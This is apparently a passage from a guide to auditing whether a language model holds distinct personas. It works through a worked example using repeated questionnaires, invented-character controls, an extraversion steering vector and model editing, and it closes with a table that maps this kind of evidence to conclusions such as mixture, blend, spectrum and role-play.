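The model's answers reflect something about these people's humour that their sociability alone does not predict. For risk, its answers are no better than the statistical model's. The tester also writes passages for 40 invented characters of the same complexity. The model's answers fit an outgoing or withdrawn real writer after about 60 words, but fit an invented character only after about 200.

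An extraversion vector applied inside the network raises the share of outgoing answers from 50% to 76%. The best of 99 random directions reaches 57% and the best of 99 vectors with shuffled labels reaches 59%, so p is 0.01 in both cases. But vectors for the invented characters produce their own traits about as well, so this result is little evidence that the persona was there before. A statistical model with two groups and one with a continuous range predict the activations for new passages equally well.

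The tester then edits a copy of the base model so that passages by withdrawn writers no longer produce withdrawn answers. In new interviews without any passage, the share of withdrawn interviews falls from 50% to 12%, and the outgoing ones read as before. The withdrawn speakers therefore seem to have the same source whether they appear unprompted or after a passage.

In 1,000 conversations with the post-trained version at its default settings, however, the intraclass correlation is 0.01 and almost all the answers are 3s. This version can play a withdrawn person when asked, but no more readily than it plays the invented characters, and it predicts withheld traits no better than the statistical model does.

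The tester concludes that the base model is a mixture of two kinds of speaker who differ in sociability and humour. Calling them complete personas would overstate the evidence, because the audit found no link with risk beyond the ordinary statistical one and no clear groups in the activations. The post-trained version has one steady character and can play a withdrawn one on request. Neither conclusion rules out rare personas, since one that appears on average once in 4,000 interviews would have had a 37% chance of never turning up.

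### From results to conclusions

A real audit will rarely match one row of this table exactly, and its conclusion applies only to the model version, prompt format and subjects tested. "Spectrum" means a continuous range of personas without separate groups.

| Conclusion | Repeated questionnaires | Context and withheld traits | Inside the network | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | Conversations form groups, and a model with groups predicts new conversations better than a continuous range | A short passage calls up each group, and unstated traits match those of real writers | Separate groups that last when the subject changes, or data too noisy to tell | Invented characters need more text, and shuffled labels give no groups |
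| Blend | Answers stay near the middle in nearly all conversations | Outgoing and withdrawn passages both leave the answers near the middle | The activations stay between the extremes as the text gets longer | The middle answers also appear with reversed statements and behavioural questions, so they are not evasions |
| Spectrum | Conversations differ, but a continuous range predicts new ones better than groups do | Passages by moderate writers call up moderate answers as easily as other passages call up extreme ones | One continuous spread without gaps | The range also fits better with new questions and a second judge |
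| Role-play on request | One steady character until a prompt assigns another | Unstated traits match real people no better than a statistical model's predictions | The role keeps features of the Assistant | Invented characters do just as well on every test |
| Undecided | Groups appear, but copying or a habit of staying consistent could explain them | The tester has no real people to compare with, or the results change with the wording | The vector does no better than random directions, or no better than vectors for invented characters | Two judges disagree, or the sample is too small for the persona in question |
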